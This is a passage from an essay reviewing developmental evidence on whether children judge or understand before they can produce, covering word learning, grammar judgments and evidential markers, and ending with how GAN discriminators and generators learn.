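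In older children, judgment is not always ahead of action. *Children do not distinguish efficient from inefficient actions during observation* tested preschoolers on picking up a hammer to pound a peg, where a good grip requires planning ahead. Preschoolers have trouble planning such actions, and they also showed no sign of distinguishing other people's good grips from bad ones on measures that included eye movements, pupil size and brain activity. Adults distinguished them on every measure. Infants' response to a needlessly long reach evidently does not extend to every kind of inefficient action. For the hammer task, the ability to judge a grip and the ability to plan one both seem to develop late.

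### Accidents and bad intentions

Warneken and Tomasello's 18-month-olds treated a dropped marker differently from a thrown one, so their helping already depended on what the adult intended. Children several years older often neglect intentions when asked for a moral judgment. In *The development of intent-based moral judgment*, Cushman, Sheketoff and colleagues (2013) told children aged four to eight about people who caused harm by accident and people who tried to cause harm but failed. Older children put more weight on what the person had intended and less on whether harm occurred. This change appeared first in judgments of who was naughty and later in judgments of who should be punished.

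Children begin to help others years before their moral judgment appears mature, but the two abilities are measured with very different tasks. An infant who returns a marker needs only to see what one person wants, while a child who hears about an accident has to remember a story, weigh a vivid injury against an unseen intention, and answer in words. Nobes, Panagiotaki and Bartholomew (2016) replicated earlier findings that children judge mostly by outcome, but the results changed when they rephrased the question about whether the act was acceptable. Four- and five-year-olds then gave intention and outcome roughly equal weight, and slightly older children relied mainly on intention.

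Part of the delay therefore comes from the test, as in card sorting. Even so, a child who judges by outcome when the test is worded one way and by intention when it is worded another does not have judgment that holds up well when circumstances change.

### Knowing what one wants

Millidge gives the example that young children know what they want, even in new situations, well before they can get it. This seems right for the first months of life. *Sensorimotor Contingencies as a Key Drive of Development*, a review of how infants learn what their movements do, concludes that until about nine months infants can come to prefer a sight or sound, and can even seem to predict what their actions will cause, but do not use this knowledge to choose an action. They start choosing actions to bring about something they want but cannot currently perceive only toward the end of the second year, a year or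 more after they first show preferences.

Young children find it harder to judge what they will want later than what they want now. In *Preschoolers' current desires warp their choices for the future*, Atance and Meltzoff (2006) let some children aged three to five eat pretzels, which made them thirsty. They then offered all the children a choice between pretzels and water, either for now or for the next day. Most children who had not eaten pretzels chose pretzels, while most thirsty children chose water, even for the next day, when they would no longer be thirsty.

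The children in the sticker study predicted their own behavior much better. Those under seven correctly expected to keep more than half of the stickers. But they were holding the stickers when they answered, so they already felt the desire that would guide their choice. The thirsty children had to predict what they would want when they were not thirsty. Millidge's statement holds for wants that the present situation arouses, even in unfamiliar surroundings, but not when a new situation would change what the child wants.

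People do not fully outgrow this mistake. When Kramer, Goldfarb and colleagues repeated the pretzel experiment with older children and adults in *These Pretzels Are Making Me Thirsty* (2017), thirst skewed the participants' choices for the next day too.

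## Understanding words before saying them

A baby who looks at the ball on hearing "ball" will usually say "ball" some months later. Linguists call a difference between what a learner understands and what the learner can say a production-comprehension asymmetry. Language lets researchers compare understanding and producing the same words in the same child, a comparison that the experiments on helping and sharing rarely made. But understanding a word differs from judging because it doesn't involve deciding whether something is good or bad, correct or incorrect.

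### Counting words

*Early lexical development* (Benedict, 1979) compared the first 50 words that eight infants understood with the first 50 they said. The infants began to understand words at about 9 months and to say them at about 12. They understood 50 words by 13 months and reached 50 spoken words at 18 months, so the delay between understanding and speaking grew from about three months to five.

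Most later figures come from the MacArthur-Bates Communicative Development Inventories, checklists on which parents mark the words their child understands or says. *Comprehension and Production in Early Language Development* (Bates, 1993) describes a list of 396 words for infants aged 8 to 16 months and one of 680 for toddlers, with norms from more than 1,800 children. *Wordbank* (Frank, Braginsky and colleagues, 2016) introduced a public database that combines such checklists.

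When Bates and colleagues interviewed the parents of 27 infants at 13 months, the parents reported that the infants understood an average of 48 words and said 12. In *Early acquisition of complex syntax in Mandarin-speaking infants*, 12 infants aged 13 to 16 months understood an average of 42 words and said 9. By 18 months, according to parents' checklists, the average child understands 262 words and says 57. In all three cases, children understand four to five words for each word they say.

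Children vary a great deal in how many words they say relative to how many they understand. Among 659 children aged 8 to 16 months, the correlation between the number of words understood and the number said was 0.65, and only 0.45 after adjusting for age. Some of these children understood 150 words or more but said very little.

*How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?* (2026) cites a survey by Bornstein and Hendricks of more than 100,000 children as showing that comprehension typically comes before production and exceeds it. The survey is better evidence that comprehension exceeds production than that it comes first, because the children were two to nine years old and most had started talking long before. Their comprehension was only slightly ahead of their production.

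### How each measure misleads

Parents can hear a child say a word, but they have to infer that she understands one. A toddler who fetches her shoes when asked may be responding to her father's tone of voice, or to seeing him at the door with his coat on. Mistaking such responses for understanding can make the gap between comprehension and speech look larger than it is. Weaver and Saffran (2025) add that parents who spend more time at home with their infants have more chances to notice what the infants understand. Bates notes that after about 16 months parents can no longer keep track of comprehension, and the toddler checklist asks only about speech.

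Some checklists also make it impossible for a child to score higher for production than for comprehension. D'Souza, D'Souza and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Comprehension–Production Vocabulary Gap Through Neural Networks and Cross‐Syndrome Evidence*, used a British version of this kind with 1,319 children. This version counts a word as produced only if the child both understands and says it, so it leaves out words that children say without understanding.

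Recordings of children's speech have the opposite weakness, because they miss words the child had no occasion to use. According to Bates, a child who can say 20 to 40 words typically says no more than five of them during a researcher's two-hour visit. The 27 infants whose parents reported 12 spoken words used an average of 1.69 in two hours of observation. Their parents reported that they understood 48 words. Dividing 48 by the observed average gives about 28 words understood for each word spoken, whereas dividing it by the 12 words the parents reported gives four.

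Laboratory tests can also miss comprehension. The same infants scored barely above chance when asked to pick a named object out of three. Bates trusted the parents more, partly because their reports at 13 months predicted the children's scores on a vocabulary test at 28 months (a correlation of 0.56). The laboratory test predicted none of the later comprehension scores. But an infant who is good at using gestures and routines might also learn words faster later. The parents' reports could therefore predict later vocabulary and still overstate how many words the infants understood without the help of gestures and routines.

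### Looking at the banana

Researchers can reduce the demands of a comprehension test by measuring only where infants look. *At 6–9 months, human infants know the meanings of many common nouns* (Bergelson and Swingley, 2012) tested 33 infants on words for foods and body parts. Each infant sat on a parent's lap in front of a screen showing two pictures, such as a banana and some hair. The parent wore a visor that hid the screen, heard a sentence such as "Look at the banana" over headphones, and repeated it aloud.

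Infants may like looking at bananas regardless of what the parent says, so the researchers compared how much each infant looked at the banana when the parent named it and when the parent named the hair. On average, a picture's share of looking time was 7.4 percentage points higher when the parent named it, and 26 of the 33 infants showed a difference in that direction. The result also held when the six- and seven-month-olds were analyzed separately. In a second version with a single complex picture, such as a table with four foods on it, 22 of the 33 looked more at the named item after hearing the word than before.

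No parent reported that their infant said any of the tested words, and 13 of the 30 who completed a checklist thought their infant understood none of them. Parents who doubted that a six-month-old understood anything evidently underestimated the infant's comprehension.

The 7.4-point difference means that infants spent about 54% of their time looking at the named picture, when infants who knew nothing would have spent 50%. As in the earlier signal-detection example, knowledge this weak can affect a choice between two pictures long before it is strong enough for a child to say the word. This is a reason not to take the experiment's gap of about six months between comprehension and first words at face value.

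The result also depends on the details of the test. *Early word comprehension in infants* (Bergelson and Swingley, 2015) reports a second experiment by the same researchers, in which 49 infants aged 6 to 16 months looked at named videos more often than chance, and the youngest again succeeded. *No Evidence of Robust Noun-Referent Associations in German-Learning 6- to 14-Month-Olds* (Steil, Friedrich and Schild, 2021) tested 42 infants with an unfamiliar man's voice and found no overall preference for the named picture. These infants did better when one of the two words was much more common than the other. *Word knowledge in six- to nine-month-old Norwegian infants?* found word knowledge only when such frequency cues were available. An infant might use these cues by looking at the more familiar thing on hearing the more familiar sound, without knowing exactly what either word means.

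Early comprehension is therefore a poor example of the robustness that Millidge describes. Bergelson and Swingley's infants recognized new pictures of bananas, which is a form of generalization, but they heard the words in a parent's voice. The effect disappeared in the German study, which changed the speaker, the language and the pairs of words, although that study cannot show which change mattered.

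Infants get much better at understanding words at 12 to 14 months. *The Comprehension Boost in Early Word Learning* (Bergelson, 2020) shows this jump in six sets of eye-tracking data, whereas parents' checklists show only a steady rise. Monthly recordings in the homes of 44 infants found little change between 6 and 17 months in how many nouns they heard or how they heard them, so the infants themselves had probably become better learners. Bergelson suggests several possible reasons, one being that starting to speak may help infants realize what words are for. If so, production would improve comprehension, much as practice with sticky mittens seems to sharpen infants' understanding of reaching.

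Looking tests also work for sentences. Bates describes experiments by Golinkoff and Hirsh-Pasek in which toddlers hear "Big Bird is hugging Cookie Monster" and see two scenes, one that matches and one in which Cookie Monster does the hugging. Children looked longer at the matching scene weeks or months before they produced sentences of the same form. Bates considered the question of order settled for sentences. However, the method works only for groups and cannot show that any particular child understood a sentence form before using it. Each child completes at most six trials per contrast and would have to get all six right for a significant result, but children typically get about four.

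### Three tests of the same grammar

In 1963, Colin Fraser, Ursula Bellugi and Roger Brown compared imitation, comprehension and production in 12 three-year-olds. They used ten grammatical contrasts, such as "The sheep is jumping" and "The sheep are jumping", each with a pair of pictures. In the imitation test, the child repeated the sentences. In the comprehension test, the child heard one sentence and pointed to the matching picture. In the production test, the child heard both sentences but not which picture each described. The experimenter then pointed to a picture, and the child had to say the matching sentence.

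The children did best at imitation, then comprehension, then production. This seemed to confirm, on closely matched material, the usual order of comprehension before production. Pronunciation was not the main obstacle, since the children could repeat sentences they could not yet use correctly.

Critics later pointed out that guessing helps more in the comprehension test. A child who points at random is right half the time, while a child who says something irrelevant in the production test is always wrong. Suppose a child knows four of the ten contrasts. In the comprehension test, guessing on the other six adds three correct answers on average, for a score of seven. In the production test, she picks one of the two sentences at random for three of the unknown contrasts and says something irrelevant for the other three. Guessing adds only one and a half correct answers on average, for a score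 of five and a half. She appears to understand more than she can say, although she knows the same four contrasts in both tests.

When C. D. Fernald repeated the experiment in 1972 with scoring designed to remove this advantage, the children did about as well at production as at comprehension. The production test was unusually easy, because the child had just heard the correct sentence and only had to choose it, rather than put it together as in ordinary conversation. Fernald's result shows that the gap can disappear when both tests offer the same two options, but not that speaking is as easy as understanding.

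### The boy who said "fis"

In 1960, Jean Berko and Roger Brown described a boy who called his inflatable plastic fish a "fis". When an adult asked whether it was his "fis", he said no and tried to correct the adult, but again said "fis". He agreed only when the adult said "fish", replying that yes, it was his "fis".

This is closer to evaluative competence than anything in the vocabulary counts. The boy could tell a correct form from an incorrect one before he could produce the correct one, and the same word tested both abilities. If he had simply learned the word wrongly, he should have accepted the adult's "fis".

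He rejected "fis" when an adult said it but did not seem to notice it in his own speech. He may have heard what he meant to say, or his "fis" may have differed slightly from the adult's. Acoustic measurements have shown that some children make a small, consistent difference between two sounds that adults hear as identical. If the boy did this, he was already producing part of the contrast he could judge, and he may have rejected the adult's imitation because it was inaccurate.

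### Why speech lags behind

Difficulty with pronunciation is the obvious explanation for "fis" and must account for some of the delay in first words, but it does not explain why the asymmetry outlasts childhood. Clark's *First Language Vocabulary Acquisition* describes the asymmetry as lifelong, since adults understand more varieties of their language than they can speak. A Londoner may understand a Glaswegian without being able to talk like one. The gap does narrow, though. Bergelson points out that kindergarteners shown a new kind of creature called a "blicket" can use the word straight away.

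Bates argued that learning to say a word requires hearing it in more detail than learning to understand it does. For example, a father at the zoo points to the giraffes and names them. His 14-month-old can learn what he means even if she catches only a fragment like "uh-RA", because she sees the long-necked animals he is pointing at. But when she says "uh-RA" to her mother at home, her mother doesn't understand. Bates connected this to children who had suffered brain damage before six months of age. Damage to the back of the left hemisphere delayed their speech but not their comprehension, whereas in adults it tends to impair comprehension. Bates proposed that this region extracts fine detail from sounds, which infants need more for learning to speak than for learning to understand. If this is right, a child who can say "giraffe" knows the word's sound in more detail than a child who only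 understands it, and a test with two pictures would not detect the difference.

Recalling a word can also be harder than recognizing it. An adult who cannot think of the word "colander" recognizes it at once when someone else says it. A speaker has to recall the word's sound, which a listener already has when working out the meaning.

Children may also know a word and be able to say it but have no reason to. This explains much of the difference between the 12 words that parents reported and the 1.69 that researchers heard. It is less likely to explain the difference between 48 and 12, since parents hear their children in many situations over many days, but a checklist still misses any word a child never chooses to use.

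D'Souza and colleagues built a neural network to study a different explanation, based on how much sights and sounds vary. Dogs look very different from one another, while the word "dog" sounds much the same each time. The network had one grid of artificial neurons for sounds and another for sights, and it strengthened the connections between neurons that were active together. It learned 20 artificial words, each from eight slightly different sounds and eight more varied sights. The researchers tested comprehension by presenting a sound and checking whether the network activated the right object, and production by presenting a sight and checking for the right word.

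Comprehension developed faster than production, even though the network did not have to control a mouth to speak. Comprehension started from the sound, which was a reliable cue, while production started from a single example of the object, which might be unusual. The researchers chose the amounts of variation partly because these produced the familiar gap, so the result shows only what could happen.

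They then applied the model to Williams syndrome, a genetic condition in which visual and spatial abilities are particularly weak. Children with the syndrome learned words late, but 47 of 67 said more words than expected for typically developing children with the same level of comprehension. Children with Down syndrome or fragile X syndrome did not show this pattern. The researchers tried 17 ways of impairing the network, and one reproduced both the delay and the smaller gap between comprehension and production. It combined smaller grids and noisier input with a disruption that stopped the visual grid from grouping similar objects. One success in 17 attempts is modest support for that mechanism. The children's data are more persuasive evidence that the size of the gap is not fixed, since a learner can be slow at both abilities and still have a smaller gap between them.

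### One grammar, two outcomes

In 1996, the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky showed that a single grammar could account for a child who understands "cat" but says "ca", without separate grammars for listening and speaking. He used optimality theory, which treats a grammar as a ranked list of rules. Speakers may break a rule only to satisfy one that ranks higher.

Suppose a child's grammar has two rules. The first is that spoken words should not end in a consonant. The second, which ranks lower, is that the spoken word should match the word in memory.

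| Task | Option | Spoken word ends in a consonant? | Fails to match memory? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saying the remembered word "cat" | Say "cat" | Yes | No | Rejected |
| Saying the remembered word "cat" | Say "ca" | No | Yes | Chosen |
| Hearing "cat" | Interpret it as "cat" | Yes | No | Chosen |
| Hearing "cat" | Interpret it as "ca" | Yes | Yes | Rejected |

When the child speaks, she can avoid the final consonant by dropping it, so the higher rule determines what she says. When she listens, someone else has already pronounced the consonant, so every interpretation breaks the higher rule equally and the lower rule determines which one she chooses. As she gets older, the two rules swap places and she starts to say "cat". Her comprehension does not change, because it was already correct.

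The proposal also fits the boy and his fish. By the same reasoning, a child who pronounces "cat" as "ca" should still take "ca" to be a different word when she hears it. The proposal works less well for words that sound alike. The German words *Rad* (wheel) and *Rat* (advice) are both pronounced with a final *t*, so the procedure would always choose *Rat*, and listeners would need context to recognize *Rad*. The proposal also explains only why children simplify the words they say, not why they don't say most of the words they understand.

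A statistical version of the idea better explains why a child might understand a word but not say it. *Unsupervised Language Acquisition* proposes that a learner has a single set of probabilities for combinations of sentences and meanings. She uses it both to find the most likely meaning of a sentence she hears and to find the most likely sentence for a meaning she wants to express. Suppose a child has heard adults name spaniels ten times, eight times as "dog" and twice as "spaniel", and has never heard "spaniel" used for anything else. From those ten examples, she will always understand "spaniel". But if she always says the most likely word when she sees one, she will never say "spaniel", because "dog" is more likely.

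### The same gap in language models

*Language production is harder than comprehension for children and language models* (Hu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the structure of the two tasks could be enough to cause the asymmetry between them. A speaker has to select one specific word, while a listener usually chooses among a few possible responses in a fairly limited context. A child who hears "giraffe" at the zoo only has to work out which thing in view it refers to, but to say "giraffe" she has to choose it over every other word she knows.

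In children, the difference between understanding a word and producing it is difficult to separate from the other things that make speaking hard, such as coordinating muscles and overcoming shyness. Language models face the same difference between the tasks, so if they also show the asymmetry, it can arise without those obstacles. Hu and colleagues found the asymmetry in both text-only models and models that handle text and images.

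The asymmetry was smaller in models with more training, just as older children can say more of what they understand. It was also larger for predicates than for nouns, as it is in children. Predicates are words such as verbs and adjectives, which describe what something does or is like.

The existence of a gap is the least surprising of these findings, since choosing one word from thousands is harder than choosing from a few options. The effect of training is not very surprising either, because the gap between the two tests in the signal-detection example was also much smaller for a learner with strong knowledge. *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (2024) warns that demanding tests can likewise make weaker models look less able than they are.

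The difference between nouns and predicates is more informative, because the number of options alone does not predict it. One plausible reason is that speakers have more choice about how to describe an event than about how to name an object. A child watching a dog chase a ball could say "run", "go", "chase" or "fast", but "ball" is the only obvious name for the ball. *Production Is Only Half the Story* (Alcock, 2017) found a similar difference in 208 infants aged 8 to 20 months learning two East African languages. Verbs made up 15% of the first words they understood but less than 10% of the first words they said.

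The match could also come from the language that children and models learn from. Both learn from language that people produce, in which nouns and predicates differ in how often they occur and how consistently people use them. Both might have trouble producing predicates because of these differences rather than because of how speaking differs from listening. An experiment could separate the two explanations by training models on an artificial language in which nouns and predicates are equally common and equally predictable.

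The study therefore supports a narrower version of Millidge's claim. Children pass tests of understanding before tests of speaking, and so, in effect, do networks. But if the structure of the tasks is enough to cause this, we don't need to suppose that children have a separate ability to understand that matures first. Understanding would come earlier because it is easier, since a listener has fewer options than a speaker.

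Hu and colleagues showed that motor control and communicative intent are not necessary for the asymmetry, but not how much they add to it in children. An 18-month-old who understands 262 words says only about 57 of them. If the structure of the tasks explained this whole gap, a model that understood 262 words would also produce only about 57. If the model produced 150, about 93 of the words the child understands but does not say would still need another explanation.

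## Speaking correctly before understanding or judging

Children usually understand words months before they say them, but in a few parts of grammar the order seems to reverse. Children use a form correctly, yet misunderstand it when others use it, or cannot tell whether others have used it correctly. If these cases are real, they are direct evidence against Millidge's claim.

### Saying how you know

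Turkish speakers who describe a past event have to choose a verb ending that indicates how they know about it. Linguists call these endings evidential markers. Someone who saw a boy arrive says *çocuk geldi* ("the boy came"). Someone who only noticed his shoes by the door, or heard it from a neighbor, says *çocuk gelmiş*. In a national survey, mothers reported that 98% of three-year-olds used the first ending and 93% used the second.

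Ünal and Papafragou (2016), in *Production–comprehension asymmetries and the acquisition of evidential morphology*, tested whether children aged three to six use these endings correctly before they understand them. In the first experiment, 36 children watched a puppet in a small theater. Sometimes the curtains stayed open while the puppet did something, such as stacking blocks. At other times, the puppet appeared with a limp balloon, and the curtains closed and reopened to show the balloon inflated. The children then described what the puppet had done.

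In the second experiment, 32 other children saw two videos of the same event, one with the curtains open throughout and one with them closed in the middle. The experimenter described one video, using one of the two endings, and asked the child which video it was. In the third, 39 more children watched a single event together with two puppets. The puppets described it in identical words except for the ending, and the child chose the puppet that "said it better".

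The table averages the results for the two endings. The first row leaves out descriptions that were not in the past tense.

| Task | Age 3 | Age 4 | Ages 5–6 | Adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used the right ending | 92% | 86% | 86% | 95% |
| Matched an ending to the right video | 50% | 52% | 61% | 91% |
| Chose the puppet with the right ending | 58% | 58% | 52% | 91% |

In the second and third experiments, no group of children did significantly better than chance. The number of options cannot explain this, because all three tasks effectively offered two. General confusion about the puppets cannot explain it either, because when the puppets disagreed about whether a toy was a giraffe or a duck, even three-year-olds chose the right one 87% of the time.

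The third experiment is one of the most direct tests of young children's ability to judge sentences, because the children only had to pick the better of two sentences about an event they had just watched. Each experiment used different children, with only 10 to 13 in each age group, but the difference between 92% and 58% is large.

Ünal and Papafragou's explanation is that speakers only have to know how they themselves learned of an event, while listeners have to work out how someone else did. They tested this with a task that didn't use the endings. Children aged four to six saw one puppet watch an event and another peek behind a closed curtain. Some children chose which puppet to ask about an action such as stacking, and others chose which video showed the action. The first group was right about the puppets' knowledge 61% of the time, and the second was right about what they had seen themselves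 73% of the time.

This supports the explanation, but the question about the puppets was also longer and more roundabout. The explanation fits the third experiment less well. The child and both puppets had seen the same thing, so the child could have succeeded by choosing the sentence she would have said herself. Children evidently do not use their own correct speech as a standard for judging other people's.

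Ünal and Papafragou describe a similar case in English. "John looks like he is sick" suggests that the speaker has seen John, while "It looks like John is sick" could also come from someone who has only seen his medicine. Children start choosing between these forms appropriately at two or three. But when researchers asked whether each form was a good or a silly way to describe a picture, children aged four to six accepted both, whether the evidence was direct or indirect. Adults mostly rejected the "John looks like" form when the evidence was indirect.

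Children must understand something about the Turkish endings to learn to use them. Ünal and Papafragou suggest that children begin with a rough association between each ending and a kind of evidence. That could be enough to choose an ending, but not to work out what another speaker has seen.

### "Bert washed him"

Suppose Bert and Ernie are both muddy, and someone says "Bert washed him". An adult takes this to mean that Bert washed Ernie. Many children under six accept that it means Bert washed himself, although they use "him" correctly in their own speech and understand "Bert washed himself". In a study by Chien and Wexler, five-year-olds accepted on 51% of trials that "Mama Bear is touching her" meant she was touching herself, which is about the rate expected from guessing.

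Hendriks (2011), in *Asymmetries between production and comprehension and the development of Theory of Mind*, explains such cases using optimality theory, which Smolensky used to explain why a child says "ca" but understands "cat". A speaker who means that Bert washed himself prefers the more specific word "himself", and so uses "him" only for someone else. A child with this preference will speak correctly. But a child who hears "him" cannot rule out Bert from the word alone. She has to take the speaker's perspective and realize that a speaker who meant Bert would have said "himself". If she doesn't, she has to guess. "Himself" causes no difficulty because it can only mean Bert. Legendre and Smolensky, in *Modeling comprehension of deictic personal pronouns*, likewise propose that adults combine the speaker's and the listener's perspectives when they interpret a sentence.

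Conroy, Takahashi and colleagues (2008), in *Equal Treatment for all Antecedents*, argued that the comprehension tests were largely at fault. In the usual test, a child watches a story and says whether a sentence about it is true. If the story gives her little reason to think about Ernie, for example, she may settle on Bert because nobody else comes to mind. With better-designed stories, four-year-olds overwhelmingly rejected the wrong reading. They freely accepted the same reading in the same stories when the grammar of the sentence allowed it, so they were not saying no to everything. When Conroy and colleagues put the flaws back, the usual errors returned. They also reviewed more than 30 earlier studies, in which error rates ranged from 16% to 82%.

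*Pronouns in competition* defends a grammatical explanation. It argues that if children merely lacked pragmatic knowledge or mental capacity, the error would not be limited to comprehension or to certain languages and types of sentence. Flawed tests could explain why the error is limited to comprehension, since a test of speech need not have the same flaws. Flawed tests less easily explain the differences between languages, unless the tests also differed.

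Conroy and colleagues have the stronger evidence for English, because they could make the errors appear and disappear by changing the test. Four-year-olds probably do know the rule, so the pronoun case is weak evidence that production comes first. But it also casts some doubt on the claim that judging is more robust, because children's understanding is easily disrupted while their speech remains correct. Conroy and colleagues link this to evidence that adults also briefly consider the wrong person while processing such sentences. Speakers have an advantage because they already know whom they mean.

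### Who is hitting whom?

In 1975, Robin Chapman and Jon Miller tested 15 children aged 20 to 32 months on word order. In the production test, the children watched an event, such as a boy doll hitting a girl doll, and described it. They put the words in the right order 84% of the time, counting both "boy hit girl" and shorter versions such as "hit girl". In the comprehension test, they heard a sentence and acted it out with toys.

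| Example of sentence | Acted out correctly |
|---|---|
| The girl is hitting the car | 93.8% |
| The boy is hitting the girl | 66.5% |
| The car is hitting the boat | 65.2% |
| The car is hitting the boy | 50.1% |

Hendriks, de Hoop and Lamers, in *Asymmetries in Language Use Reveal Asymmetries in the Grammar*, explain these results with two rules. The first is that the doer of the action comes first in the sentence. The second is that a living thing should act on a lifeless one, rather than the reverse. A child who has just seen a car hit a boy cannot change that fact by rearranging her words, so only the first rule affects what she says. But when she hears "The car is hitting the boy", she can satisfy the second rule by taking it to mean that the boy is hitting the car. This is the reverse of Smolensky's example, in which a child can avoid a conflict between rules only when she speaks.

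The explanation predicts which sentences children find easiest and hardest, but not the exact results. If children always ranked the second rule higher, they would get "The car is hitting the boy" wrong every time instead of half the time. They would also always understand "The boy is hitting the girl", because both characters are alive and only word order can show who is hitting whom. Hendriks and colleagues suggest that other cues also influence children, such as what they see and know about the world.

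A later study found a similar gap between production and comprehension, but the looking experiments with Big Bird and Cookie Monster, described earlier, suggest that understanding comes first. Acting out a sentence is partly a test of production, because the child has to plan an event and carry it out with two toys. Chapman and Miller's results may therefore show that acting out a sentence is harder than describing an event, not that children speak correctly before they understand.

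### Asking children what sounds right

Researchers have also asked children directly whether sentences are well formed, but early attempts did not go well. In 1964, Roger Brown and Ursula Bellugi asked a two-and-a-half-year-old whether "two shoes" or "two shoe" was right, and the child replied, "Pop goes the weasel!"

Lila Gleitman, Henry Gleitman and Elizabeth Shipley had more success in 1972 with three girls aged 26 to 30 months. Holobow's thesis (1984) describes the study in detail. Each girl first watched her mother judge commands such as "Find the cup" and "Cup the find" as "good" or "silly", then took a turn herself. On average, the girls called 84% of the normal full sentences good, but also 61% of the reversed ones. This suggests some sensitivity to word order, but an adult would have rejected nearly all the reversed sentences. When the girls tried to fix a sentence, they usually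 changed its meaning. For example, one turned "Iron up the pick" into "Iron the clothes".

In a study published the same year, Jill and Peter de Villiers used puppets to test children aged from two years and four months to three years and nine months. One puppet said things "all the wrong way round", and the child's puppet had to correct it. Only the children with the most advanced speech could reliably judge reversed word order. Less advanced children could reject absurd commands, such as "Throw the sky", but not ungrammatical ones. They were judging what a sentence asked for rather than its grammar.

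Holobow tried the good-or-silly game with ten children aged about two. Four gave no judgments, and only one used both "good" and "silly". Children who spoke in longer utterances offered more judgments, but older children did not. Eight or nine months later, Holobow asked seven of the children to repeat ungrammatical sentences. Two corrected most of them, and four usually repeated them unchanged.

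Children's own word order is much better than these judgments suggest. Bloom's *Syntactic distinctions in child language* examined the everyday speech of 14 one- and two-year-olds, who almost never broke the English rule against putting an adjective before a pronoun, as in "big he". In another study, however, four-year-olds correctly judged reversed sentences only about 65% of the time. Five-year-olds were nearly perfect, but in a third study only 22% of kindergarteners could reliably tell normal sentences from scrambled ones, while most second graders could. Six training sessions with constant feedback did not improve the judgments of another group of kindergarteners.

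The age at which children can judge grammar therefore varies by several years depending on the test, but in most tests it comes well after they can speak in ordinary sentences. Part of the delay must come from the task itself, because a child has to ignore what a sentence means, think about its form, and understand that "silly" refers to that form. Judging is the more demanding task here, whereas speaking usually was in the earlier comparisons of understanding and speaking.

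Judging does not always lag behind speech, though. Stan Kuczaj asked children to judge verb forms such as "eated", a mistake young children often make. The youngest, aged three and four, accepted these forms 77% of the time, while the oldest, aged about eight, accepted them 19% of the time. A child who says "eated" and approves of it is applying the same mistaken rule in both cases, so neither ability is ahead.

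### Following a sentence without evaluating it

One girl in Holobow's study threw the ball when she heard "Throw the ball" and also when she heard "Ball throw". She understood both commands but showed no sign that she noticed the second was wrong. Listeners often understand speech without noticing every mistake, such as when a tourist gives them garbled directions. Good listeners may notice fewer mistakes because they work out the meaning so easily.

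A toddler who understands far more words than she says has therefore not shown that she can evaluate more than she can produce. Comprehension may be necessary for many judgments, since a child who does not know what "sky" means cannot see why throwing it is absurd. But understanding words does not provide a standard for judging, so vocabulary norms support Millidge's claim only indirectly. Judging grammar means deciding whether a sentence follows the rules of a language, not whether an outcome is desirable. Children's early rejection of "Throw the sky" comes closer to judging an outcome, but it shows only that they recognize an impossible request.

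A defender of the usual order can reply that children may react to bad sentences long before they can explain what is wrong with them. Shipley, Smith and Gleitman (1969) gave commands to two-year-olds who spoke in short phrases such as "throw ball". The children responded more often to full sentences, such as "Throw me the ball", than to commands in their own style. In *Does comprehension precede production?* (1977), Petretic and Tweney tested 36 children at three stages of early speech and, unlike Shipley's group, found that even the least advanced speakers responded more accurately to adult sentences than to childlike ones.

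These children treated full sentences differently from ones like "Throw ball" before they could produce full sentences themselves, much as the boy who said "fis" preferred the adult's "fish". But they may have found full sentences easier to understand, or been more used to hearing them from adults. Neither explanation requires the children to have thought that "Throw ball" was wrong.

A child's response to a bad sentence can also count as a success or a failure depending on what the researcher wants to measure. In a study by Wetstone and Friedlander, young children heard scrambled requests such as "You how jump me show". The researchers counted jumping as a relevant response and puzzlement as a nonrelevant one, and were surprised that the children with the most advanced speech gave fewer relevant responses. Holobow argued that puzzlement was the more fitting reaction, which would mean that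 the children with the most advanced speech were better at judging the sentences.

Whether children produce the ending in "she jumps" before they understand it depends on which ability a researcher tests. In studies that Ünal and Papafragou cite, infants responded to correct use of the ending at 19 months, and children added it to unfamiliar verbs at two or three. They couldn't reliably use it to tell whether a sentence was about one thing or several, as in "The sheep jumps" and "The sheep jump", until after age five. The infants may only have recognized a familiar pattern of sounds, so their response is better evidence of discrimination than of judgment.

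## Neural networks trained as judges and as producers

Researchers can train neural networks as a judge and a producer on the same data and test either one at any point. They can't do this with children, because nobody can control everything a child hears or teach her to judge sentences while keeping her from speaking. Researchers have mainly studied two kinds of neural network judge. One is the discriminator in a generative adversarial network (GAN), the leading method of generating images in the late 2010s. The other is the reward model that developers use to train chatbots.

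### How an adversarial network learns

*Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) introduced a pair of networks that learn together. The generator turns random numbers into samples, such as images. The discriminator takes an image x and outputs D(x), the probability that the image is real rather than generated.

Training alternates between two steps. In one, the discriminator receives a mixture of real and generated images, and training adjusts it to give the real ones higher probabilities. In the other, the discriminator stays fixed, and training adjusts the generator so that its images get higher probabilities. Both steps use the same objective:

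min_G max_D  E_x[log D(x)] + E_z[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

The first term averages over real images x, and the second averages over the random inputs z that the generator turns into images G(z). Training adjusts the discriminator to increase the sum and the generator to decrease it.

The best possible discriminator for a given generator has a simple form. Let p_data(x) be how common an image is among real images and p_g(x) how common it is among generated ones. For that image, the discriminator should choose the D that maximizes p_data log D + p_g log(1 − D). The maximum is where p_data / D = p_g / (1 − D), which gives

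D*(x) = p_data(x) / (p_data(x) + p_g(x))

Suppose half of the real pictures show dogs and half show cats. The generator's pictures look perfectly realistic, but only 10% of them show dogs. The best discriminator gives a dog picture a score of 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.1), or about 0.83, and a cat picture 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.9), or about 0.36. If it labels every dog real and every cat generated, it classifies 50% of the real pictures and 90% of the generated ones correctly, or 70% overall. Since dogs score higher, training makes the generator produce more of them. Once half of its pictures show dogs, both scores are 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5) = 0.5.

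With any data, D* is 1/2 everywhere when the generator matches the real distribution exactly. In this ideal case, training ends with a perfect producer and a judge that can only guess whether a sample is real.

The same dog picture scored 0.83 at first and 0.5 later, so the score does not measure quality. A discriminator detects what a particular generator still gets wrong, which is a narrower task than telling better images from worse ones. The formula also leaves the score undefined for images that neither source produces, so the ideal final discriminator could give any score to an image of static.

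GANs are also a poor test of which ability comes first. The generator never receives real images and learns about them only through the discriminator's scores, so the method itself requires the discriminator to pick up a feature of real images before the generator can.

### When the judge gets too far ahead

Real training seldom reaches the ideal end point. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the usual convergence guarantees do not apply when the generator and discriminator are both neural networks. A common problem is that the discriminator becomes much better than the generator.

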